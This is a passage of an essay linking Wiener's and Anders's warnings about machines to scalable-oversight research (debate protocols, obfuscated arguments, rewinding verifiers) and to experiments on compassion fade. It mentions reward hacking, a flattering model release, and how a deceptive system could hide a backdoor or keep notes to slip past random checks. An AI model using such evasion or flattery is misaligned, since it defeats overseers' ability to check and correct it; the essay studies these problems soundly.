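where each f measures one feature and each w is its weight, and the program plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to go through the record of past games. It works out which weights would have best matched the games that were won as opposed to those that were lost, and it plays on with those. The programmer supplies the list of features, and experience supplies the weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, Wiener reported, such a program could be markedly better at checkers than the person who wrote it. It had to that extent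 escaped its maker's complete control. Its endgame was still clumsy, because it used the same strategy on an almost empty board as on a full one.

Wiener allowed that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If a machine acts faster than people can work out what it is doing, he wrote, their "criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a driver whose senses report a danger too slowly hits the wall before being able to stop. People keep control only while U < T, where U is the time they need to understand what a machine is about to do and T is the time the machine needs to do something irreversible. Faster machines shorten T. If a machine also learns, U grows, because the designer no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

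An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work well but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could stop it at any time but went bankrupt because he learned six months too late that he should have.

The other half of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's goal. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a draft Wiener wrote for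 *The New York Times* in 1949, in which he already warned that machines would do what people asked for and not what they ought to have asked for.

Wiener applied both points to nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would be used to program the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival for a "nominal victory on points."

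In both this example and the MacArthur story, a computer evaluates a war using a score. Anders objects to anyone consulting the computer. Wiener asks whether the score measures the right thing and whether a person could intervene before it is too late. The second problem doesn't arise for Anders's officials, who had their answer within seconds and could have spent weeks considering it before anyone acted on it.

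Wiener therefore described the evaluation gap, chiefly as a limit on what people can judge in the time available. He came close to the stronger sense when he warned that understanding might not arrive "within any given number of years or generations", because a delay that long amounts in practice to not understanding. He offered no method by which a weaker judge could supervise a stronger machine, and he did not consider that a machine trained on the judge's preferences might learn to please the judge. Both problems matter in the later research.

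Wiener ends the article by discussing a different shortfall. He says a scientist works inside a process so slow that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life. To tell whether science serves the human ends he cares about, the scientist must imagine the future course of history, which is difficult and only partly possible. Wiener writes that we must "always exert the full strength of our imagination" to see where our new powers may lead, an effort Anders had already called for in 1956.

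Wiener treated the two shortfalls as one kind of problem, a mismatch of time scales. In the first, the machine is too fast for the person, and in the second, the person is too quick and short-lived for history. If he was right, the two gaps would have a common cause. But I don't think this explains the part of Anders's account that deals with feeling. Differences of speed can explain why someone fails to foresee an effect, but not why someone who knows the effect feels so little about it. The bomber pilot who was thinking about his refrigerator had time to picture the people below, and more time would not obviously have helped him.

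### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. A machine is not a genie and has no will, Samuel wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Believing otherwise, he argued, means believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

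Samuel was right that a program's behaviour comes from the rules its programmer writes, and the weights in his checkers program did follow from such rules. But this doesn't answer Wiener's point that the programmer had not chosen those weights and could not tell soon enough what they would lead to. People who know the axioms of geometry by heart are still surprised by theorems, even though every theorem follows from the axioms. Wiener's argument about purposes also doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, another of his examples, nearly drowns the boy by doing exactly what he told it.

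Samuel's criticism applies better to another passage, in which Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters. Wiener argued there that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and spoke of the dominance of machines coming nearer. The checkers program gave little support to this claim about who will rule.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in his later years. He thought Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. Freethink also concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. Samuel was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer, partly because he expected computers to remain far below the human brain in organisation and complexity. Samuel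 pointed out that this had been a mistake, and mentioned chips that would soon hold a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. On balance, this correction strengthens Wiener's warning, because people have less time to understand machines if they improve faster than he expected. Samuel's account of a calm man who became obsessed also fits poorly with the 1949 draft.

Later events favour Wiener on the question of control. Engineers who train AI models today specify how the weights should change, but the data determine their values, as happened on a tiny scale in the checkers program. Nobody intended the simulated robot of 2017 to only appear to grasp an object. One can trace this behaviour to the reward, as Samuel would have done, but the researchers discovered it by watching the robot, not by reading their own instructions. OpenAI recognised the fault in the flattering version of GPT-4o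 only after releasing it.

The same case shows a limit to Wiener's argument. The company soon withdrew the update, so people understood the problem while they could still do something about it. Late criticism is disastrous only if the action is irreversible, and most of what software does can be undone. Samuel could also fairly say in 1981 that no learning machine had started a war. But the computers of those two decades mostly followed explicit programs, so their good record is little evidence about machines that learn. It is also a weak test of Wiener's claim about what happens when machines outrun human understanding, because few of them could.

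Some people who worry about AI have read Wiener's article. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that parts of the article overlap strongly with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

### What Anders's readers mean when they write about AI

*Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, uses the Promethean gap and Promethean shame to criticise talk of AI as either an incredible miracle or an incredible horror. Both present AI as something that will happen to humanity. The article turns attention back to people's responsibility for producing AI, and it follows Anders in calling for moral imagination. It treats the gap as one between making something and taking responsibility for it. It adds a warning that the capacity for moral responsibility may atrophy. In 1956 Anders described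 feeling as almost rigid, so in his account the gap widened because the power to make things grew. If the capacity for responsibility also weakens when people stop exercising it, the gap widens further.

Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* is mainly about dependence. It describes a society that uses AI systems for more and more of its life, from summaries and job applications to decisions about life and death. People begin to measure themselves by speed, scale and efficiency, in which they cannot match the machines, and staying outside the system becomes steadily harder. The essay draws on the 1964 open letter to Adolf Eichmann's son in which Anders warned that the whole world was turning into a machine and people into its parts. It also mentions the gap between production and imagination as a reason people stop feeling responsible for what they do through technology.

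The essay uses "align" to describe people adapting themselves to the logic of their technologies. Readers from AI research may find this confusing, because in their field alignment normally means making a system do what people want. People could adapt themselves in this way even to a perfectly obedient AI system. If anything, they would rely more on a system that made no mistakes.

*On the Soul and Its Discontents* is chiefly concerned with effects that nobody can imagine. It describes the slippage between the harm that people do by pressing a button, or by typing a prompt into an AI system, and their capacity to comprehend that harm. It reads the 1980 passage on computers the same way, saying that the real problem for Anders was our inability to comprehend so much productivity or its effects. That is a fair summary of his 1956 book, but the 1980 passage is about data that people cannot use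 and do not need. The essay also retells the MacArthur story as history, and as the start of a practice of outsourcing decisions about war, with damage and death beyond anyone's power to imagine. It leaves out that in Anders's version the computer advised against the wider war.

Dawsey mentions AI early in his article as one of the worries that have drawn readers to Anders. At the end, he asks socialists whether technologies like AI so outpace humanity's "moral and imaginative capacities" that people become obsolete. His question applies the Promethean gap, which Anders described in 1956, to AI.

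Neither Dawsey nor the two Political Theology essays discuss how anyone would find out whether an AI system's answer is correct. The closest they come is a remark in *On the Soul and Its Discontents* that people faced with ChatGPT, or even a spell checker, "go blank" and defer almost automatically to what they think is faster and more accurate than they are. People who defer in this way leave the output unjudged, but someone using a spell checker could usually look the word up, just as Anders's officials could have asked whether the war was just. People who give up a judgement out of habit can take it back, and better methods of checking will not help much until they want to use them. The overseer in Wiener's article, by contrast, wants to judge the machine but cannot do it in time.

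## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Wiener left open how a slow judge could supervise a fast machine. Computer science offers a reason for hope, because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding it. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who looks for them by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before finding that it equals 83 times 97. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication.

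The difference grows quickly with the length of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications by the school method, which a computer does in an instant. Dividing their product by one candidate after another could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist (8,051 is 90² − 7², so its factors are 83 and 97), but nobody has published one that is fast for every very long number. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found such a method. The Defiant found no public confirmation (*Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors*, 2026).

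### Finding and checking

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this number have a factor below 90?" belongs to NP, because the factor itself is the certificate. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The definition of NP doesn't require a certificate for "no" answers, and nobody knows a short one that would always show that a very large Sudoku has no solution.

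Every question in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger (P ≠ NP), though nobody had published a proof by late November 2026. By then, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP about how long some NP problems must take to solve, and had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. After both results, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

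Oversight requires answers to be quick to check. For questions in NP, a certificate can be checked quickly by definition, whether or not P equals NP. If P equaled NP and someone found a practical way to exploit that, overseers could find many answers themselves and would have less need of a stronger system.

A more serious restriction is that most useful outputs, such as treatment plans, come without a certificate. A formal proof has one, since a computer can check it line by line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models wrote in 17.4 million lines.

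*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to sort ways of training AI. Training resembles P when people can demonstrate the task themselves, and NP when they can only recognise success, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Irving and colleagues wanted a method for harder tasks, where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, and a critic's objection may itself have a flaw that somebody must point out.

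### Questioning a stronger party

A checker can ask questions as well as read a certificate. In a standard classroom example, a colour-blind man has a friend who claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The man holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and decides at random whether to swap the balls. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees the colours always knows. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

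In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover may be able to convince it of a false one except with small probability (soundness). In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that such proofs exist for every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether a player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

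Random questions work well only if a false claim must cause errors in many places. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who tests a conference schedule by checking one randomly chosen requirement at a time. If the schedule has 1,000 requirements and a single clash, a hundred checks will miss the clash about nine times in ten. Shamir's proof avoids this problem by turning the whole computation into algebra, where one false step forces errors almost everywhere.

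That trick requires a computation that can be written down completely as mathematics, and nobody can do this for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that theorists therefore treat human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers each question without showing how the answer was reached. A proof method "relativises" if it works with any such box, and Shamir's doesn't. This is the main theoretical reason for bringing in a second AI system.

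People also make mistakes when they check, which the classical theory leaves out. Zhang and colleagues account for these mistakes and find that each extra check helps catch false claims but also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects a claim at the first failed check, a true claim passes thirty checks only about 55% of the time.

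### Debate

In the method Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The full case for either place would cover beaches, prices, weather and every objection to every point. These arguments would form a tree with a vast number of branches, and the judge follows only one path through it. That path is evidence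 about the whole tree because each debater chose the arguments that most hurt the other's case. For the same reason, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play and reading the final score.

The method is clearest for a sum. Suppose Alice claims that eight payments (31, 12, 47, 25, 60, 18, 9 and 33) add up to 245, when they actually add up to 235. Bob says the total is wrong. Alice must then give a total for each half of the list, and the two totals must add up to 245. Bob picks the half whose total he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single payment is left.

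| Payments in dispute | Alice's total | True total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 245 | 235 | Alice says 115 and 130; Bob disputes the 130 |
| 5 to 8 | 130 | 120 | Alice says 78 and 52; Bob disputes the 52 |
| 7 and 8 | 52 | 42 | Alice says 9 and 43; Bob disputes the 43 |
| 8 | 43 | 33 | The judge looks at payment 8 |

The judge makes three additions, looks at one payment and rules against Alice. Alice had to put the extra 10 somewhere in the list, and Bob would have followed it wherever she put it. If her total had been right and her answers honest, Bob would have had no false half to point to and would have lost at the last payment. A list of 1,048,576 payments needs only twenty rounds, so the judge makes twenty additions and still looks at one payment. But Bob has to know which half is wrong in each round, so he must have added up the whole list.

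Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H that answers yes or no. After one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Complexity theorists already knew that any question in PSPACE can be written this way, with polynomially many alternations in the length of the question and an easy check at the end. A debate plays out this formula as a game, so for any question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right verdict. Unlike Shamir's result, this still holds when the judge consults an oracle, such as a person.

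The judge may not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of it the judge must inspect. In its cross-examination procedure, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation built from s elementary operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a billion operations, that is 33 bits, 30 of which identify the step Bob chose. This result addresses the first meaning of scalable oversight, in which human attention is scarce, and leaves little room for improvement on that problem.

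### What debate assumes

The theorem describes perfect players. A debate to count all the primes with up to 100 binary digits needs roughly 100 rounds and one easy check at the end. But an honest debater has to know how many primes lie in enormous ranges, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps. They called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

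Irving and colleagues based their case for using debate with real systems on one claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can count on it, because debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of them truthful, and this may not be realistic. Training could also fail to teach the systems to debate well. Irving and colleagues imagined a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so the first one to lie again wins.

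The human judge is another weak point. Splitting a dispute into smaller claims does not help if the judge gets the last one wrong, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long may come down to one inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could still check its logical form, but conceded that readers would probably feel uneasy about this. Trials with people and models have since begun to test how well judges perform. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even debaters who follow all the rules of their task can disclose information they shouldn't.

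### When neither side can find the flaw

The sum example works because Bob can always find the false half. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which he can't. A debater breaks an easy question into hard parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing them.

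Their main example is finding factors, which opened this section. A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If p is an odd prime, then dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. Refined versions of this test work on numbers that nobody can factor.

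Suppose Alice claims such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one of the ten statements is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. He can only pick a range at random, and Alice then splits that range into ten smaller ones. If only one range contains a factor each time, his chance of picking the right range three times in a row is one in a thousand.

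In this case Bob could win by explaining the test. But the judge also needs a general rule for cases where Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere and cannot say where. Siding with Alice would let obfuscated lies win, while siding with Bob would let anyone defeat a long, correct argument with the same complaint. Refuting such a lie is harder than telling it, so the claim Irving and colleagues relied on fails.

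### Probabilities in place of a pointed finger

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob then needs only polynomial work to win if she is wrong. The protocol also covers steps that involve chance, as long as small changes in the probabilities change the result only slightly. It works only for questions that have a complete argument of manageable length. The 2025 paper notes that for a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

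Prover-estimator debate, the subject of that 2025 paper, brings back the splitting and changes Bob's job. It runs as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks it is to be right. The more he agrees with her, the larger her first reward.
2. Alice breaks the claim into parts, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate for the claim was too high or too low. The rules compare it with what his new estimates imply. She gains in proportion to the inconsistency if she has the direction right, and loses if she doesn't.
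4. Alice chooses a part for the next round. In the last round human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates in the comparison.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true part, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She gets almost no reward from these errors, and she has already lost the first reward because his estimate for her main claim was low. The proof shows that Bob, using somewhat more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot tell apart from the truth on average.

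This protection also makes things harder for honest provers, because Bob can defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts slightly. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one is wrong, so ρ is 100. Mathematical proofs are therefore close to the worst case for this kind of debate, and the 2025 paper suggests checking them by computer and reserving debate for empirical evidence.

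If an argument is unstable, a liar still cannot expect to gain. The honest prover also loses, however, and people miss a correct answer. This is safer than accepting a false one, but how many correct answers people miss depends on how often important arguments are stable, which nobody has measured. The guarantee covers average rewards over many debates, so a single verdict can be wrong. The bound on Bob's extra work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. Actual training might need far less work, but the proof does not show this.

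The main theorem in an early preprint of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability did not meet the proof's requirements. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and they are co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

### Doing without the second debater

Much of the theory published in 2026 tries to remove the assumption that one of two AI systems is truthful. Chen and colleagues return to a single prover. No single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on an oracle, because the result may depend on all the oracle's answers, and a verifier would then have to check them all. They therefore consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change.

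Random checking can still work if the conclusion is robust to a few errors. Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion from millions of small judgements, and the conclusion could be false only if more than 5% of them were false. If it is false, a person who checks 60 judgements at random has less than a 5% chance of missing every false one, whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten million. Chen and colleagues think this condition is natural when the judgements come from people. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn would be unreliable anyway.

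The prover must not be able to use earlier questions to adjust its later answers. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this by having the verifier save the AI model's state, ask a question, and restore the saved state before asking the next one. This reset, which is impossible with a human witness, leaves the model with no memory of earlier questions. In a test where a program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for human judgement, the verifier consulted the program about 76 times instead of up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere the verifier does not reset.

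Debate may differ less from these methods than it seems. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees.

Robust computations exclude an important case, the program with a hidden back door. A million-line program can be unsafe because of a few lines, and changing a single judgement about them changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Sixty random checks would almost certainly miss those lines. A deceptive system would put the fault in as few places as possible, so exposing it would require a capable opponent willing to point it out. Single-prover methods therefore suit an overseer worried about widespread poor work better than one worried about sabotage.

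### Other ways to divide a judgement

In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person breaks a question they cannot answer into smaller ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result until it can answer the larger question directly, and the person uses the improved system on a harder question. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, applies the idea to evaluation. People first train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use the assistants to help judge harder ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) groups the two methods as ways of splitting a hard evaluation into pieces that people can supervise and recombine.

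Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification, and in theory both methods can answer equally hard questions. In practice, they differ in who chooses the smaller questions. In amplification, the person or a model imitating the person chooses them, so a weakness that nobody thinks to ask about stays hidden, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to look for it. Amplification also suffers from obfuscated arguments, because a person who combines ten plausible answers can't tell that one of them is false.

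### Questions with no agreed standard

All of these methods need something that settles the last small claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only statements that are definitely true or false. They also point out that the formal work on debate and on single provers treats human judgements as defining what is correct. The oracle that supplies those judgements in the proofs cannot be wrong, because the right answer is defined as whatever follows from its replies.

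The theorems therefore guarantee only that a perfect debate gives the verdict that a person's own judgements would lead to if somebody could collect and combine them all. The judge needs very little effort, but if those judgements share a bias, such as the preference for fluent answers that misleads a reward model, the debate will reproduce it. The 2025 paper lists systematic human error among the problems that its protocol does not solve.

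For a question such as whether a war is just, there may also be no single oracle. Two thoughtful judges can agree on every fact and still judge the last small claim differently, so that Alice wins before one and Bob before the other. Debate could still help by showing them exactly where they disagree, but no protocol can choose between them. Irving and colleagues anticipated that someone might believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments, and they proposed experiments to find out.

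### Imagining and feeling an effect

Some of this theory applies to the effects of an action as well as to outputs. "This strike would kill a hundred thousand people" is a factual claim that depends on smaller ones, such as how many people live in the area and which way the wind blows, and an opponent could expose a planner who had misstated one of them. But a dispute about the future ends with something that has not happened yet, so the judge cannot look at it as the judge could in the dispute over the payments. Irving and colleagues observed that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. They also found that their simplest method fails for processes involving chance, because a dishonest debater can choose a series of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is extremely improbable. The 2024 protocol handles chance only where small changes have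 small effects, which is often not true of wars and epidemics.

These methods work because the judge has to examine very little, so they don't help the judge imagine or feel what the answer describes. Suppose the list contained death tolls from a million districts instead of eight payments. After twenty additions and a look at one entry, the judge could be sure that the reported total was false without having pictured anyone who died. Anders would have called this knowing without grasping. Similarly, twenty right answers convince the colour-blind man that the balls differ, but don't show him red or green.

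Splitting up the task does not help either. Someone who has checked two halves of a sum can add them to get the total, but no similar rule turns grief for one person, felt a thousand times, into grief for a thousand people. If Anders was right that people can mourn one victim at most, dividing the dead among many mourners would leave each mourning one, and the person who gives the order might still feel nothing.

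The rule for cases nobody can judge may carry over to the Promethean gap. Prover-estimator debate rejects an argument when neither side can show that its parts hold, even though this loses some good arguments. Anders hoped that people who failed to feel enough fear would hold back in a similar way. But the protocol can apply its rule because Bob, the estimator, expresses his doubt as a number, and a person in that position has no such signal.

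## Experiments on how feeling responds to large numbers of victims

Anders supported his claims about feeling with anecdotes. Economists and psychologists have since tested similar claims for other reasons, mostly by asking people to help strangers. Anders ran together two claims, that feeling has a ceiling and that it shrinks as the number of victims grows. The experiments can help separate them, because people's response to more victims should level off if feeling has a ceiling and fall if it shrinks. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, draw the same distinction and find signs of both patterns in earlier research.

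The best-known case of levelling off is a survey about birds. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in March 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage with surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect wildlife they may never see. It hired researchers to test such surveys. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls how much they would pay to protect migrating waterfowl. One group was asked about saving 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. All three gave essentially the same answer, and later writers usually quote averages of $80, $78 and $88. Desvousges was surprised, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

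Exxon had an interest in discrediting these surveys. But in 1993 a US government panel took this insensitivity to scale seriously enough to require that future surveys show answers changing with the size of the damage. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later pointed out that each person had seen only one number, whereas shoppers can compare alternatives. Surveys that allow comparison have found more sensitivity. The amounts are also weak evidence about feeling. Someone may offer $80 because that is what they usually give to a good cause, even if more deaths would sadden them more.

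### Lives as a share of the total

The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi once remarked that he would risk his life for one suffering man, but that "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, quote him and compare this failure with the way the senses work. A candle lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight. For brightness, loudness and much else, experiments fit a power law,

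perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

where k sets the scale and β is usually below 1. If β is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. An earlier study of deaths in wars found a β of 0.32. At that value, a war that kills nine times as many people seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write three times, which would need a β of 0.5.) But when the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, which is almost exact proportion. So people's judgement of size, at least, has no fixed limit of this kind.

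Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called the effect psychophysical numbing. They distinguished it from psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used for Hiroshima survivors who very quickly stopped feeling. Slovic and others later widened Lifton's term to cover any case where feeling doesn't grow in step with the number of people harmed.

In one study, 162 students decided whether a small country should send a water-purifying plane to camps of Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. Students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 people, but 59% when it held 250,000. These figures leave out students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp. In another study by the same researchers, 165 students played the head of a foundation and stated how many lives a treatment must save each year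 to deserve $10 million. About 65% required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28% who gave the same figure for every disease had a median of 100.

The effect weakened when the same students ranked three treatments side by side and knew how many lives each would save. Only 16% then ranked them by the share of patients saved, and most preferred the treatment that saved the most people. The direction of the effect may also vary. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues set out to repeat the first two studies, and their title, *Numbing or sensitization?*, raises the possibility of the opposite effect.

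These students seem to have preferred saving a high proportion of the people at risk. Jenni and Loewenstein consider this preference the main reason why people spend more to save identified victims, since rescuers who reach a single trapped child have saved everyone at risk. In Anders's examples, the number of victims grows but feeling does not increase, whereas here the number of people saved stays the same and only the number at risk grows.

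The psychologist Christopher Olivola's explanation, written for the British Academy, does not involve emotion. He proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most fatal events have low death tolls, so people learn to tell small tolls apart much better than large ones. His model predicts that sensitivity will differ between countries according to the disasters they are used to. If so, the limit can change with experience.

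### From one child to eight

In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues concluded that people's response may begin to fall as early as the second victim. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one child, either a girl called Rokia or a boy called Moussa, gave 24.5 kronor on average. Those who read about both gave 21.5. The difference is small and only just statistically significant. It was larger among 208 students who only said what they would give (37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two).

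In a further experiment, 107 students saw one, two and eight children while sensors recorded the muscles used in smiling and frowning. The average gift fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, which would give each of the eight less than 3 kronor. Activity in the smiling muscle also fell, while activity in the frowning muscle was highest for eight children, though not significantly so.

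A third experiment, in which 131 students said what they would give, added groups of children described as one family.

| Children shown | Would give (kronor) | Positive feeling (0–5) | Negative feeling (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Two, unrelated | 25.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Eight, unrelated | 20.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Two, one family | 32.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Eight, one family | 32.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

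The feeling that shrank was a pleasant one, something like the warmth people get from helping. The negative feelings in the last column did not shrink, and they are closer to the mourning, remorse and fear that Anders wrote about. The results therefore support the stronger of his claims, that feeling shrinks as numbers grow, less than they first appear to. They are better evidence about why people stop giving than about whether people can grieve.

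### One named victim

Rokia had already appeared in a well-known American study. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a request to donate to Save the Children. Some requests described Rokia, a seven-year-old facing hunger in Mali. Others presented statistics, for example that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect.

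Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson cut the average gift for Rokia to $1.36 and left the gift for the millions almost unchanged, at $1.26. In a later experiment with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," Small and colleagues wrote. This is discouraging for Anders, who hoped that people who noticed how little they felt would try to feel more. But although the lesson reduced gifts to Rokia in the first experiment, participants' reported feelings did not differ significantly between the groups.

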